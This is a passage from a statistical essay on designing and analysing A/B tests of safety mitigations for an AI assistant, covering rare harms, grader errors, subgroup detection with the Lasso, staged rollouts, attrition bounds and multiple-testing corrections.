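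A trait usually stays in the model only if a difference of one standard deviation in the trait changes the effect by more than 0.00015, which equals the average effect when the mitigation cuts the harm by a tenth. A trait that half of users share has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the effects in the two halves must differ by more than 0.0003, or twice the average effect. In Gelman's scenario they differ by 0.000075, a quarter of the required difference. Because λ is proportional to 1/√n, the trait would reach the threshold with 16 times as many users, the same factor as before.

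For a trait that 1% of users share, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the difference must be 0.0015, which is the difference when the mitigation doubles the group's risk. A test with two million users would contain about 10,000 members of the group in each arm, with 15 bad outcomes expected under control and 30 under treatment. The Lasso would set the coefficient to zero about half the time, so a zero does not rule out a doubling of the group's risk. When the Lasso did keep the trait, the penalty would remove much of the estimated harm.

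Other ways to set the penalty don't solve this problem. In Guan and colleagues' theorem, an error bound that holds with 90% probability requires a penalty more than 20 times as high as this one. Cross-validation can choose a lower penalty, which keeps more real differences but also more accidental ones. Denoising barely lowers σ if all users have the same risk. And as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, conventional statistical inference isn't possible after the Lasso, so the analyst can't put a conventional confidence interval around the zero estimate to see how much harm is compatible with it.

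### When the company knows who is at risk

The experiment needs fewer users if the harm is concentrated in users whom the company can recognize in advance. Suppose 1% of users have a baseline risk of 10%, and the mitigation cuts that risk by a tenth, to 9%. The company needs about 13,500 of these users in each arm to detect the reduction. If it enrolled users without selecting them, it would need 1.35 million per arm to include that many.

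That second number is only about 9% lower than the number needed by a test that ignores the group. If all the harm occurs in this group, the overall rate is 0.1%, and a test that ignores the group needs 1.49 million users per arm. The saving from knowing who is at risk is close to the saving from denoising with a perfect risk model. It is larger if other users have bad outcomes that the mitigation doesn't affect. If these add 0.15 percentage points to the overall rate, the test that ignores the group needs 3.8 million users per arm.

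The larger gain is that the company can measure outcomes for 27,000 people instead of nearly three million, so it could run follow-up surveys or have clinicians read the conversations. It could also limit the test to the high-risk group.

It is optimistic to assume a group with a 10% risk, but the risk is likely to be somewhat concentrated. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for harm was substantially more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and that it mostly rose with the user's vulnerability. To use vulnerability as a trait, the company would need to assess it from users' conversations before the test.

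### Errors in the labels

Nobody can read the conversations of two million users, so a company has to rely on an automated grader to find the bad outcomes. Suppose the grader catches 80% of real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of unaffected users. Among a million control users, 1,500 have a bad outcome. The grader flags 1,200 of them and about 1,000 others. The observed difference between the arms shrinks by a fifth, and the false alarms add noise. The test now needs about 2.3 million users per arm, compared with roughly one million with perfect labels.

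False alarms increase the required sample size much more than missed cases do. With no false alarms, missed cases would increase it by only a quarter. But if the grader wrongly flags 1% of unaffected users, which would be a good result for many tasks, the company needs more than 12 million users per arm. The share of users wrongly flagged also grows with the number of conversations each user has, so a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations will wrongly flag about 2% of users who have 20 conversations each.

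OpenAI describes the same problem. It has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, and it compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If such a test is wrong about 1% of healthy people, it flags about 100 of them for each sick person. The problem is much smaller in the group with a 10% risk, where a grader with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate raises the number of users needed by only about 45%.

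The errors in these examples are the same in both arms, so they make the effect look smaller but don't reverse it. A mitigation that changes how the assistant writes could make the error rates differ between arms. Suppose the cautious answers mention crisis lines more often and the grader treats those mentions as a sign of a bad outcome, so that its false-positive rate is 0.10% in the control arm and 0.11% in the treatment arm. If true positives fall by 0.012 percentage points and false positives rise by 0.010 points, the measured benefit is only 0.002 points, and a larger sample would not correct this bias.

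One remedy is for people to review every user the grader flags, without knowing which arm the user was in. In this example, the grader is correct for about 55% of the flagged control users and 50% of the flagged treated users. With a million users per arm, about 2,200 would be flagged in each, enough to detect this difference in about nine tests out of ten. Counting only confirmed cases also removes the false alarms. If the reviewers are always right, the test needs about 1.24 million users per arm, and the reviewers have to check about 5,400 people in all.

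However, reviewers are not always right. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the assistant's responses in serious mental health situations were desirable. Agreement may be higher on ordinary conversations, but a company would probably still need several reviewers for each difficult case and a precise definition of a bad ending.

### Users who never meet the mitigation

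Most users in the distress example never show signs of distress, so both versions of the assistant treat them identically. Including these users shrinks the average effect. Suppose the mitigation fires for 5% of users and raises their well-being by 0.1 points on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1. The average effect across all users is then 0.005 points, and the company needs about 628,000 users per arm to detect it. If the company could analyze only the 5%, it would need about 1,570 of them per arm, which means enrolling about 31,400 users per arm.

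Some mitigations reach even fewer people. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers chat for more than three hours without a break. A warning that appeared only after three hours would leave at least 98% of them unaffected.

Triggered analysis limits the comparison to users whom the mitigation could have affected. The company logs the first detection of distress for each user in both arms, running the detector silently in the control arm. The analyst compares triggered users' later outcomes between the arms, then multiplies the difference by the share of users who triggered to get the average effect across all users. In *Zero to Hero*, a paper from Airbnb, Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021) estimate that triggered analysis cuts the variance by a factor of about 20 when 5% of users trigger, which matches the well-being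 example.

Leaving out untriggered users helps much less when the harm is rare. Chen, Liu and Xu of LinkedIn derive the reason in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), where they distinguish outcomes that can occur only after the trigger from those that also occur elsewhere. If bad endings occur only after the trigger, the outcomes of untriggered users are all zero and add almost no noise. If 5% of users trigger and 3% of those have a bad ending, the overall rate is 0.15%, and by their formula, leaving out the other 95% of users reduces the variance by only about 3%. It does, however, remove the false alarms a grader would produce among those users. With 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the company would need about 1.27 million users per arm instead of 2.3 million.

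A deployment experiment needs a log of when control users would have received the mitigation. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters, describes OpenAI's finding that nearly half of teenagers paused or ended their chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. OpenAI presented this as evidence that its measures work. Some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway, but the reported figure has no comparison group, so we can't tell how many. A test would have recorded when control users were due a reminder and counted how often they stopped within five minutes.

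Triggered analysis rests on two assumptions, which *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states formally. Whether a user triggers must not depend on anyone's arm, and the mitigation must have no effect on users who don't trigger. The first assumption fails easily. At LinkedIn, about 10% of triggered experiments used to be biased, and Chen and colleagues describe several causes. In one test, a promotional box stopped appearing after a member had seen it more than twice or clicked on it. The code checked this rule before logging the member, and only treated members could meet it, so the most active treated members dropped out of the analysis. In another test, a better job-recommendation model led some "passive" job seekers to look at more jobs. LinkedIn's classifier then relabeled them as active, which removed them from the test.

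Both mistakes could occur with the cautious answers. The software might stop logging detections once it has changed the assistant's tone, or the new tone might change what users say and therefore whether the detector fires again. Recording only the first detection avoids both problems, as long as the arms did not differ in what they showed users before that detection.

The standard check is a sample ratio test, which tests whether the share of triggered users in each arm matches the allocation probability. In the earlier example of a late distress label, the control arm had 1,000 labeled users and the treatment arm had 600, although users were split evenly between the arms. The chi-squared statistic for these counts is 100, well above the 5% critical value of 3.84.

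When the harm is rare, a logging fault can bias the result even though the arms pass the test comparing their user counts. Suppose each arm has 50,000 triggered users, and 3% of them, or 1,500, will have a bad ending. If a logging fault drops 150 of those 1,500 from the treatment arm, the rate of bad endings appears to fall by about a tenth. The arms then have 50,000 and 49,850 users, a difference that could easily arise by chance, so the company has to check the logging code as well as the counts.

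Sometimes the control arm can't record triggers, for instance when users choose to turn on a new feature that only the treatment arm offers. For this case, Deng and colleagues reweight the control users to resemble the treated users who did not trigger, check that the two groups have similar outcomes, and use any remaining chance difference to correct the overall estimate. In one real experiment this cut the variance by a factor of 60. The simplest version assumes that, among users with the same recorded traits, those who would trigger and those who would not have the same outcomes without the feature. That is implausible for a distress detector, because distressed users are more likely to have bad endings whatever their recorded traits, so it is safer to run the detector silently in the control arm.

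A new model version can change every response, so the company would have to generate both models' answers to each message to find where they differ in a way that matters. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) reduces this work by checking only a sample of cases for differences. Sampling introduces a bias that shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size.

### Which limit binds

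For a common outcome such as well-being, the noise from weighting can be the main obstacle to detecting a small effect. Detecting a gain of 0.02 points takes about 39,000 users per arm if the analyst centres the scores by subtracting their mean, but about 667,000 if the mean is 4 and the analyst doesn't subtract it. For a harm that affects 0.15% of users, failing to subtract the mean adds only about 1,500 users to a requirement of nearly a million.

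Serious harms are hard to measure first because they are rare, but the grader's false alarms can become a larger problem unless it has very high specificity or people check its work. The ability to detect which users respond differently is usually limited by the size of the group or of the difference. The Lasso may not reliably detect a group that makes up 1% of users and has twice the risk, while opposite effects in two large groups are fairly easy to detect.

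A company could measure something more common than the harm itself, such as thumbs-up ratings, but these may fall when safety improves. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. A mitigation that made such conversations rarer could therefore lower the ratings.

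## Staged rollouts and users who leave

If a test keeps the same split between arms throughout and records every outcome, comparing the arms' rates within each group gives almost the same answer as weighting. Weights matter more when users' chance of receiving the mitigation changes during the test, or when some outcomes are missing.

### When the treated share changes

Companies often give a new version to a small share of users, watch for faults, and then raise the share in stages. *SQR* (2018) reports that experiments at LinkedIn averaged four such stages in 2015, and that people there chose more than 300 different sequences.

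Suppose the cautious answers have no effect on anyone. A million users enter the test in week 1, when 1% get the treatment, and a different million enter in week 2, when 50% do. In both arms, the harm rate is 1% in week 1 and 2% in week 2.

| | Treated users | Harmed | Control users | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 990,000 | 9,900 |
| Week 2 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 |
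| Both weeks | 510,000 | 10,100 (1.98%) | 1,490,000 | 19,900 (1.34%) |

The pooled rates make the mitigation appear to raise harm by almost half because 98% of the treated users entered in the bad week, compared with a third of the control users. Pooling can even reverse the sign of an effect, which is known as Simpson's paradox. If the mitigation prevented a fifth of all harm in each week, the pooled treatment rate would be 1.58%, still 19% above the control rate. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (2009), by a team at Microsoft, warns that gradual rollouts make it easy to choose the worse variant this way.

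Weighting by each week's p removes the error. A harmed treated user counts 100 times in week 1 and twice in week 2, so the treatment total is 100 × 100 + 10,000 × 2 = 30,000. The control total is 9,900/0.99 + 10,000 × 2, which is also 30,000. Dividing by two million users gives 1.5% in both arms.

Using the overall treated share, 25.5%, in place of the weekly values would bring back the false increase and could also create false differences between groups. Heavy users tend to enter a test early because they are more likely to open the assistant on any given day. Suppose the mitigation has no effect, and all the heavy users entered in week 1 and all the light users in week 2. Weights based on 25.5% would then produce an apparent benefit of 1.3 percentage points for heavy users and an apparent harm of 2.6 points for light users, and a Lasso would probably keep usage frequency as a predictor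 of the effect.

A changing mix of users can bias the estimated effect even when p is constant. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) simulates a 30-day experiment in which participants' activity level changes over time. In that simulation, stopping after a week would almost always overestimate the effect.

### Keeping large weights under control

Correct weights can make an estimate less precise. In the example, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.052 percentage points, compared with 0.028 for week 2 alone. Adding the first million users nearly doubles the standard error because the estimate for their week depends on about 100 treated users who were harmed, each counted 100 times.

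One remedy is to stratify, or compare the arms within each stage and then combine the differences. Yelp's *Analyzing Experiments with Changing Cohort Allocations* (2021) demonstrates two ways to do this on simulated data with no true effect, in which the treated share rises from 10% to 50%. Pooling the stages gave conversion rates (the share of visitors who requested a quote) of about 20% for the old version and 27.5% for the new one. Averaging the rates across stages, weighted by each stage's total number of users, removed the gap, as did adding the stage as a predictor in a regression.

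Yelp found that the two versions performed similarly, but its simulations used the same effect in both stages. The regression gives each stage a weight proportional to n·p(1 − p), where n is its number of users. In the example above, that puts 4% of the weight on week 1 and 96% on week 2, and lowers the standard error to 0.027 points. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) shows that these weights minimise the variance when the effect is constant over time. If the effect varies, the regression estimates a weighted average that can differ from the average effect over all users. Suppose the mitigation raised harm by 0.2 points in week 1 and had no effect in week 2. The average effect over all users would be 0.1 points, but the regression estimate would average 0.008 points.

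Another remedy is to cap the weights. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) explain in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* that this lowers the variance but adds a bias that remains however large the sample is. A common choice is to treat probabilities below 0.05 as 0.05, which limits weights to 20. In the example, this cap would lower the weighted treatment rate from 1.5% to 1.1% and leave the control rate at 1.5%. The standard error would fall to about 0.018 points, so the analyst would report with great confidence a benefit of 0.4 points that does not exist.

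Normalised weights are safer. To normalise, the analyst divides each arm's weighted total by the sum of its weights instead of by the number of users. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives an example with ten units that all have an outcome of 1. One unit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being observed, and the others each have a 1 in 2 chance. If the unlikely unit and four others are observed, the plain estimate of the mean is about 10,000, while the normalised estimate is exactly 1. Normalising adds a small bias because the denominator is now random, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

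Normalising usually reduces the variance, but not always. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, treats normalised and augmented weights as different ways of cancelling part of the randomness in the plain estimate, and derives corrections that can cancel more. The gain is small for a rare harm, and in the two-week example normalising changes the standard error by less than 1%. Normalising also can't correct the bias from capping the weights. With weights capped at 20 and then normalised, the estimated treatment rate is 1.83%, a false increase of 0.33 points.

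An analyst who uses the denoised Lasso on a staged rollout should put each week's p into W and include the week among the traits that predict the outcome. The company can also avoid the problem by keeping the two arms equal in size at every stage and leaving everyone else out of the comparison, as in the Google Labs test.

### When earlier results set the allocation

Some experiments use adaptive allocation, in which software moves traffic towards the version that seems to be doing better. This is attractive for testing a safety mitigation because fewer users encounter the worse version, but it makes p depend on earlier users' outcomes.

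Fiez and colleagues describe a marketing test in which such an algorithm had sent most traffic to the existing message after day 8, but the experimenter found that the new message had done better on most days. Rates had changed over time while the split was also changing, which made the overall averages misleading, and the algorithm used those averages to allocate traffic. Weighting each outcome by that day's p gives an unbiased estimate, but its variance can be very large if an arm's share becomes very small.

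Adaptive allocation biases simple averages even if the true rates never change. Suppose harm affects 2% of users in both arms, and the first stage puts 5,000 users in each. If chance produces 110 harms in the treatment arm and 100 in the control arm, the treatment looks worse and gets only 1,000 of the next 10,000 users. Its final rate will be about 2.17%. If chance produces 90 harms in the treatment arm instead, it gets 9,000 of the new users and ends near 1.93%. These two cases average 2.05%, above the true 2%, because an arm that starts badly gets less new data to correct its estimate. The control arm has the same bias, so the biases cancel here, but they need not when the true rates differ.

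Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, study a similar two-stage design. They find that weighting by the known p removes the bias, but the estimate is precise in runs where an arm gets plenty of traffic and erratic in runs where it gets little. Mixing the two kinds of run gives a distribution with heavy tails, so the usual confidence intervals are unreliable. To fix this, they start from the augmented outcome and give less weight to periods when the arm's probability was small. This introduces a slight bias that vanishes in large samples. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) applies a similar idea to rules that choose a version for each user, giving later data less weight the more aggressively the algorithm favours one version.

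These results concern averages and the value of such rules. The error bound Guan and colleagues prove for the denoised Lasso assumes a random sample of independent users and a p that stays a fixed distance from 0 and 1, but an adaptive test can violate both conditions.

Optimizely, which sells software for A/B tests, uses a simpler approach. It estimates the effect separately within each period when the allocation stays constant, then averages the estimates, weighted by traffic. In its simulations with changing rates, adaptive allocation without this step exceeded the intended 10% limit on false discoveries by up to 150%.

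### Users whose outcomes go missing

The cautious answers may drive away the users most at risk. Someone who gets a stiff reply on a bad night may delete the app, and the company will never learn how that person was doing at the end of the month.

Suppose each arm has 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 have a 10% risk of harm and the rest a 0.5% risk. The mitigation changes nobody's risk. Everyone in the control arm stays, and 1,450 of them are harmed, a rate of 1.45%. In the treatment arm, half of the high-risk users leave before the company can record an outcome. Among the 95,000 who remain, it records 500 harms in the high-risk group and 450 in the low-risk group. That is a rate of 1.0%, so the mitigation appears to lower the rate of harm by almost a third.

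Counting the missing users as unharmed makes this slightly worse, giving a rate of 0.95%. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) notes that analysts in industry routinely enter zero for any user whose event they have not yet observed. Entering zero makes sense for revenue to date, since a customer who has left has bought nothing more, but when the outcome is harm, it counts every user who leaves as a good result.

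Weights can sometimes correct for departures. Let R be 1 if the company observes a user's outcome and 0 if it does not, and let r be the chance of observing it, given the user's arm and traits. The weighted outcome becomes Y·W·R / r. If the company had recorded before the test which users were at high risk, it would estimate r as 0.5 for treated high-risk users and 1 for everyone else. The 500 harms it observed among treated high-risk users would then count double, which would restore the total of 1,450.

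Weighting works only if, among users with the same arm and recorded traits, those who leave have the same risk as those who stay. Randomization doesn't ensure this, because the company assigns the arm but users decide whether to leave. Suppose the high-risk group in the treatment arm consists of 5,000 users with a 15% risk and 5,000 with a 5% risk, the company can't tell them apart, and the first 5,000 leave. The arm then has 700 recorded harms, 250 from the remaining high-risk users and 450 from everyone else, which is a rate of 0.74% among those who stay. Weighting raises the rate to 0.95%, still far below the true 1.45%. Weighting can also increase the bias. In simulations of genetic studies, *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* found that selection weights from a wrong model sometimes caused more bias than the selection they were meant to correct.

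The correction also breaks a condition of the denoised method, which needs known probabilities, because r is always estimated. The terms that Guan and colleagues add leave the effect unchanged only if the weights average zero among users with the same traits, and W·R / r meets that condition only if r is right. If r is really 0.5 for treated high-risk users but the model estimates 0.6, their weights add up to only five-sixths of what they should. With a 10% risk in both arms, this error produces a false benefit of 1.7 percentage points before denoising. Subtracting accurate predictions for each arm can correct the error, but the method now needs either r or the predictions to be right.

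### Bounds as an alternative to weights

An analyst who doubts these assumptions can report the range of effects consistent with the data. In the example with 5,000 missing users, the treatment rate would be 0.95% if none of them were harmed and 5.95% if all were. The control rate is 1.45%, so the effect is between a fall of 0.5 percentage points and a rise of 4.5 percentage points. This range requires no assumption about why people left, but it's too wide to guide a decision. Even without chance error, the company couldn't confirm a one-tenth cut in harm if more than about 0.15% of treated users were missing.

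Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, are narrower because they cover only users whose outcomes the company would observe in either arm. They also assume the mitigation affects staying in only one direction, so that it drives some users away but never keeps anyone who would otherwise have left. Ferman, Siqueira and Possebom (2026), in *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization*, stress that this assumption doesn't follow from the experimental design and needs its own justification.

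In the example, 5% of the control users (5,000) would have left under the treatment, but the analyst can't tell which. Removing them raises the control group's harm rate to 1.53% if none of them were harmed, and lowers it to zero if they include all 1,450 harmed users. The treatment group's harm rate among those who stayed is 1.0%, so the effect is between −0.53 and +1.0 percentage points.

Recorded traits can narrow the range further. If the analyst knows who is at high risk and trims only within that group, where all the departures occurred, the range becomes −0.53 to +0.53 points. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) also covers cases where the mitigation drives users away in some groups and retains them in others. This is plausible if the cautious answers frustrate people with a long-term illness but reassure other users. *Nonparametric Estimation of Truncated Conditional Expectation Functions*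 (2021) estimates such bounds for users with particular traits, so an analyst could report a range for the effect on one group.

Ferman and colleagues show that the standard Lee bounds are invalid when the treated share differs between stages of a rollout, and that trimming within each stratum becomes unstable if the strata are small. They instead combine inverse probability weights with a single trimming share for the whole test. But no version of Lee bounds covers the people the mitigation drove away, who may be the ones the company most needs to know about.

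The company can learn about those people by contacting some of them. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) lists this approach, called double sampling, among the existing remedies. If the company contacted a random 500 of the 5,000 leavers and 400 answered, the share of treated users with unknown outcomes would in effect fall from 5% to 1%. The first range would then be about one percentage point wide instead of five, plus some sampling error. Staff would have to ask users who stayed the same questions, since a survey may reveal harms that don't appear in the logs.

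### Problems that weights do not solve

No choice of p can correct a wrongly recorded arm or outcome. In an even split, half of people with two accounts get a different version on each, and each account's record then contains effects of the other version. A person who uses two companies' assistants may respond to a stiff answer from one by taking the question to the other. The first account stays active, so the user doesn't count as missing, but any harm that follows appears only in the other company's logs.

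Effects can also spread between users, for instance if treated users post the assistant's advice in a forum that control users read. *Just Ramp-up* (2024) finds that a staged rollout can help, because combining data from stages with different treated shares shows how outcomes change as more people get the new version. Its mathematical analysis assumes that nothing else changes between stages and that effects don't carry over from one to the next, so it wouldn't cover the two-week example. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, consider platforms where people mix with AI-run accounts and the company can't see who is human or who influences whom. They estimate the effect on humans from group averages, but have tested the method only on a simulated platform where language models played both the humans and the AI-run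 accounts.

The treatment's effects can similarly leak into the control arm when a company trains one model on data from both arms. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) studies this problem in simulations and proposes a way to weight the training data, a different use of weights from those described above. In the distress example, a detector retrained each night on all conversations would learn from users who had changed how they write because of the cautious answers, and would then behave differently in the control arm too.

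If the company replaces the model halfway through the test, the comparison within each period is still valid, provided both arms switch at the same time. But the mitigation may work differently with the new model. An average over the two periods would then not describe the effect with either model, so the analyst should estimate the effect for each model separately, which leaves fewer users for each estimate.

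## Testing whether a subgroup really responds differently

Suppose the Lasso, fitted to the test of the cautious answers, keeps long-term illness as a trait that raises the risk of a bad ending. The company needs to know whether this is a real harm or a chance pattern. The usual tool is a confidence interval around the coefficient, but its formula assumes that the analyst chose the trait before seeing the outcomes. The Lasso selects traits because their estimates in these data are large, so its list includes both real differences and chance patterns. This causes the limitation that Guan and colleagues acknowledge.

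In their own voting model, the letter's effect rises and then falls with the number of past votes, but the table has no standard errors. Guan and colleagues report that the researchers who ran the experiment could not reject the hypothesis that the effect was the same at every level of voting history. Other studies of voter mobilization do find such differences, so the pattern may well be real, but the coefficients alone aren't enough to establish that.

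### What a search does to chance findings

If a mitigation affects nobody, a test of one trait at the 5% level gives a false finding 5% of the time. With 50 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the average number of false findings is 2.5. Correlation between traits usually lowers that chance but doesn't change the average. In *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, Xie, Chen and Shi (2018) simulated 30 groups of users with no true effect. Testing each group at the 5% level flagged three.

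Searching many groups for the one harmed most also exaggerates the harm. Suppose a test has two million users in 50 separate groups of equal size, the harm rate is 0.15%, and the mitigation does nothing. Each group has 20,000 users per arm, so its estimated effect has a standard error of 0.039 percentage points. The largest of 50 independent estimates is on average 2.25 standard errors above zero, or 0.087 points, so the mitigation would seem to raise the risk in the worst-looking group by 58%. Each group's estimate is unbiased on its own, and the bias comes from picking the largest. Real harms are exaggerated in the same way, because a group is more likely to look worst when chance has raised its estimate.

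Measuring several outcomes further increases the number of tests. *Treatment Effect Detection with Controlled FDR under Dependence for Large-Scale Experiments* (a 2021 paper on online experiments) describes platforms that track thousands of metrics. Testing just four outcomes for each of 50 traits takes 200 tests, which at a 5% significance threshold would produce ten false findings on average if the mitigation had no effect.

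### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 50 traits, each test then needs a p-value of 0.001 or less, which means an estimate at least 3.29 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, but the company needs 2.2 times as many users to keep 80% power.

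A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the k-th of m a limit of kq/m, where q is the false discovery rate the analyst will tolerate. It then accepts every trait up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. Suppose the four smallest of 50 p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.012, and the rest are far above their limits. With q at 5%, the first four limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, so the procedure accepts three traits, while Bonferroni would accept only the first.

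Xie and colleagues built this into a toolkit at Snap and apply it to the same weighted outcome, Y·W. They subtract the estimated average effect from each user's value, regress the result on a yes-or-no column for each group, and pass the p-values to the procedure. In one real test, they used the toolkit with q at 20% and found that a new layout had very different effects in English-speaking countries and elsewhere. They then realized that the layout favored non-English content and suppressed good content in English.

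Unlike countries, traits such as age and illness overlap. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure exceeded its limit on the false discovery rate when variables were correlated and effects were small. For such traits they use knockoffs. The analyst creates an artificial copy of each trait that has the same correlations with the other traits but no link to the outcome, then runs the Lasso on the originals and copies together. A trait is selected only if it enters the model sufficiently earlier than its copy. In a second Snap experiment, Benjamini–Hochberg selected one group and the knockoff method selected none.

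For a safety mitigation, a fairly high q can make sense if a finding only triggers a closer look. A q of 20% means that about one flagged group in five is a false alarm, which takes some staff time to check. But none of these corrections limits the number of harmed groups the analyst misses, and stricter corrections increase that number.

### Intervals from a debiased Lasso

The debiased Lasso corrects the shrinkage caused by the penalty. For each trait, the analyst isolates the part that the other traits don't predict, measures how strongly the model's errors still vary with that part, and adds a corresponding correction to the coefficient. In the example with eight users, a penalty of 0.05 shrank the coefficient on heavy use from −1.0 to −0.8, so the correction is −0.2. A penalty of 0.25 shrank it to zero, so the correction is −1.0. The corrected coefficient is −1.0 in both cases. Under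 suitable conditions, the corrected estimates are approximately normal in large samples, so the analyst can compute a confidence interval for every trait, including those the Lasso dropped.

With one trait, the debiased Lasso is ordinary least squares. With 50 traits and two million users it would be very close to it, so a company in that position could skip the Lasso and regress the cleaned weighted outcomes on all 50 traits, with standard errors that allow for unequal noise. Debiasing becomes useful when there are thousands of columns, for example because the analyst has added many combinations of traits. It then depends on the true model having very few non-zero coefficients, an assumption that Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, consider strong. With either method, an analyst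 who computes 50 intervals is running 50 tests and has to correct for multiple testing.

### Finding a group in one half and testing it in the other

Sometimes nobody can count the tests, because the analyst has tried several models, outcomes and groupings. Sample splitting avoids the need to count. The analyst divides the users at random, searches the first half in any way to produce a short list of groups, and then compares the arms within each group using only the second half. Users in the second half had no part in choosing the groups, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid. If the list has three groups, the analyst corrects for three tests.

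A company needs 1.57 million users per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, from 0.15% to 0.3%, in a preselected group that makes up 1% of users. The table shows how this chance, called statistical power, falls at the same test size when the company is less sure which group to examine. The calculation assumes uncorrelated traits and, for the last row, the Lasso penalty σ√(2 ln k / n).

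| How the company tests the group | Chance of detecting the doubled risk |
|---|---|
| The only group named in advance | 80% |
| One of five groups named in advance, Bonferroni correction | 59% |
| One of 50 traits, all tested on all users, Bonferroni correction | 31% |
| Lasso on half of the users, test on the other half | 19% |

Halving the data makes every standard error 1.4 times as large, and the group has to be detected in both halves. The Lasso selects the trait in the first half 38% of the time, and the test on the second half confirms it 51% of the time. Testing every candidate on all the data is therefore better than splitting when an analyst can list them all. Splitting is worthwhile when there are too many candidates to list or the model doesn't produce p-values.

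### Sorted groups, calibration and ranking

It is easier to test whether the model has found any real differences at all. Chernozhukov and colleagues treat the model's predictions as a score that may be wrong, and use the second half of the data to measure how the score relates to the true effects. This works with any model, even one whose predictions don't converge to the true effects.

For sorted group effects, the analyst ranks the users in the second half by predicted effect, divides the ranking into, say, fifths, and estimates the mitigation's effect in each fifth. If the model predicts real differences between users, the estimated effects in the top and bottom fifths should differ. The analyst can then compare the average traits of users in those two fifths.

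The calibration test fits a line through the same data:

Y·W = β₁ + β₂(S − mean of S) + noise-reducing terms + error

where S is the predicted effect. β₁ is the average effect, and β₂ is the covariance of S with the true CATE divided by the variance of S. A β₂ of 1 means that predicted differences are the right size on average, and 0 means that the predictions are unrelated to the true effects. If a model predicts +2 points for half of users and −2 for the rest, and the true effects are +0.5 and −0.5, β₂ is 0.25. Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that this regression can be very imprecise without the noise-reducing terms. The terms are functions of the traits multiplied by W, the same device that Guan and colleagues later used to denoise the Lasso.

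They applied both tools to an experiment that brought microcredit to randomly chosen villages in Morocco and surveyed 5,551 households. With an elastic net as the model, β₂ for business profit was 0.24, with a 90% interval from 0.08 to 0.42, so the model picked up real differences but overstated them about fourfold. The average effect on profit was 1,554 dirhams, with an interval that included zero. In the top fifth the effect was 10,707 dirhams (1,628 to 19,032), and in the bottom fifth it was −1,227 (−7,273 to 5,003). The data therefore support a gain for some households that wasn't visible in the average, but they don't show that microcredit harmed anyone.

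Rank-based measures don't require choosing a number of groups. The measure in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Fleming and colleagues, 2021) takes the effect among the top-ranked share u of users, subtracts the average effect among all users, and averages the difference over all values of u. In the earlier table of 100,000 users, the cautious answers harmed half of users by one point and helped the other half by one. If a model ranks all the harmed users first, the difference is one point for every u up to a half, then falls to zero when u covers everyone. With equal weights, the average is 0.69 points, compared with an expected zero for a random ranking. Like the uplift curve, the measure does not depend on the size of the predictions, so it would not penalize the Moroccan model for its exaggeration.

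### What cross-fitting recovers

With a single split, the analyst tests the model on only some of the users. With cross-fitting, the analyst ranks the users in each fold with a model trained on the other folds and averages the results, so the test uses every user. However, the folds are no longer independent.

Suppose there is one trait, two folds and no true difference in effects. If chance makes new users look worse off in both folds, each fold confirms the other's ranking, and if they look worse off in one fold and better off in the other, each fold contradicts the other's ranking. Either way the two results agree in sign, which makes a chance pattern look like strong evidence. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (He and Yan, 2026) proves that the calibration test's false-finding rate in this setting is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, at the 5% level. For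 sorted groups with one trait, its simulations gave a rate of 9.1% with two folds and 19.3% with 50. The problem remains with many traits, where the usual standard error is only about 0.78 of the true one, which works out to a false-finding rate of nearly 13%.

Several methods address this problem. *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity* (Wager, 2024) tests each fold only with models trained on earlier folds, which removes the feedback but leaves the first fold out of the test. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the split many times, take the median p-value and double it to be safe. *Reply to: Comments on "Fisher-Schultz Lecture"* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods in simulated experiments with 1,000 people.

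| Method | False findings, one split | False findings, 100 splits | Power, one split | Power, 100 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
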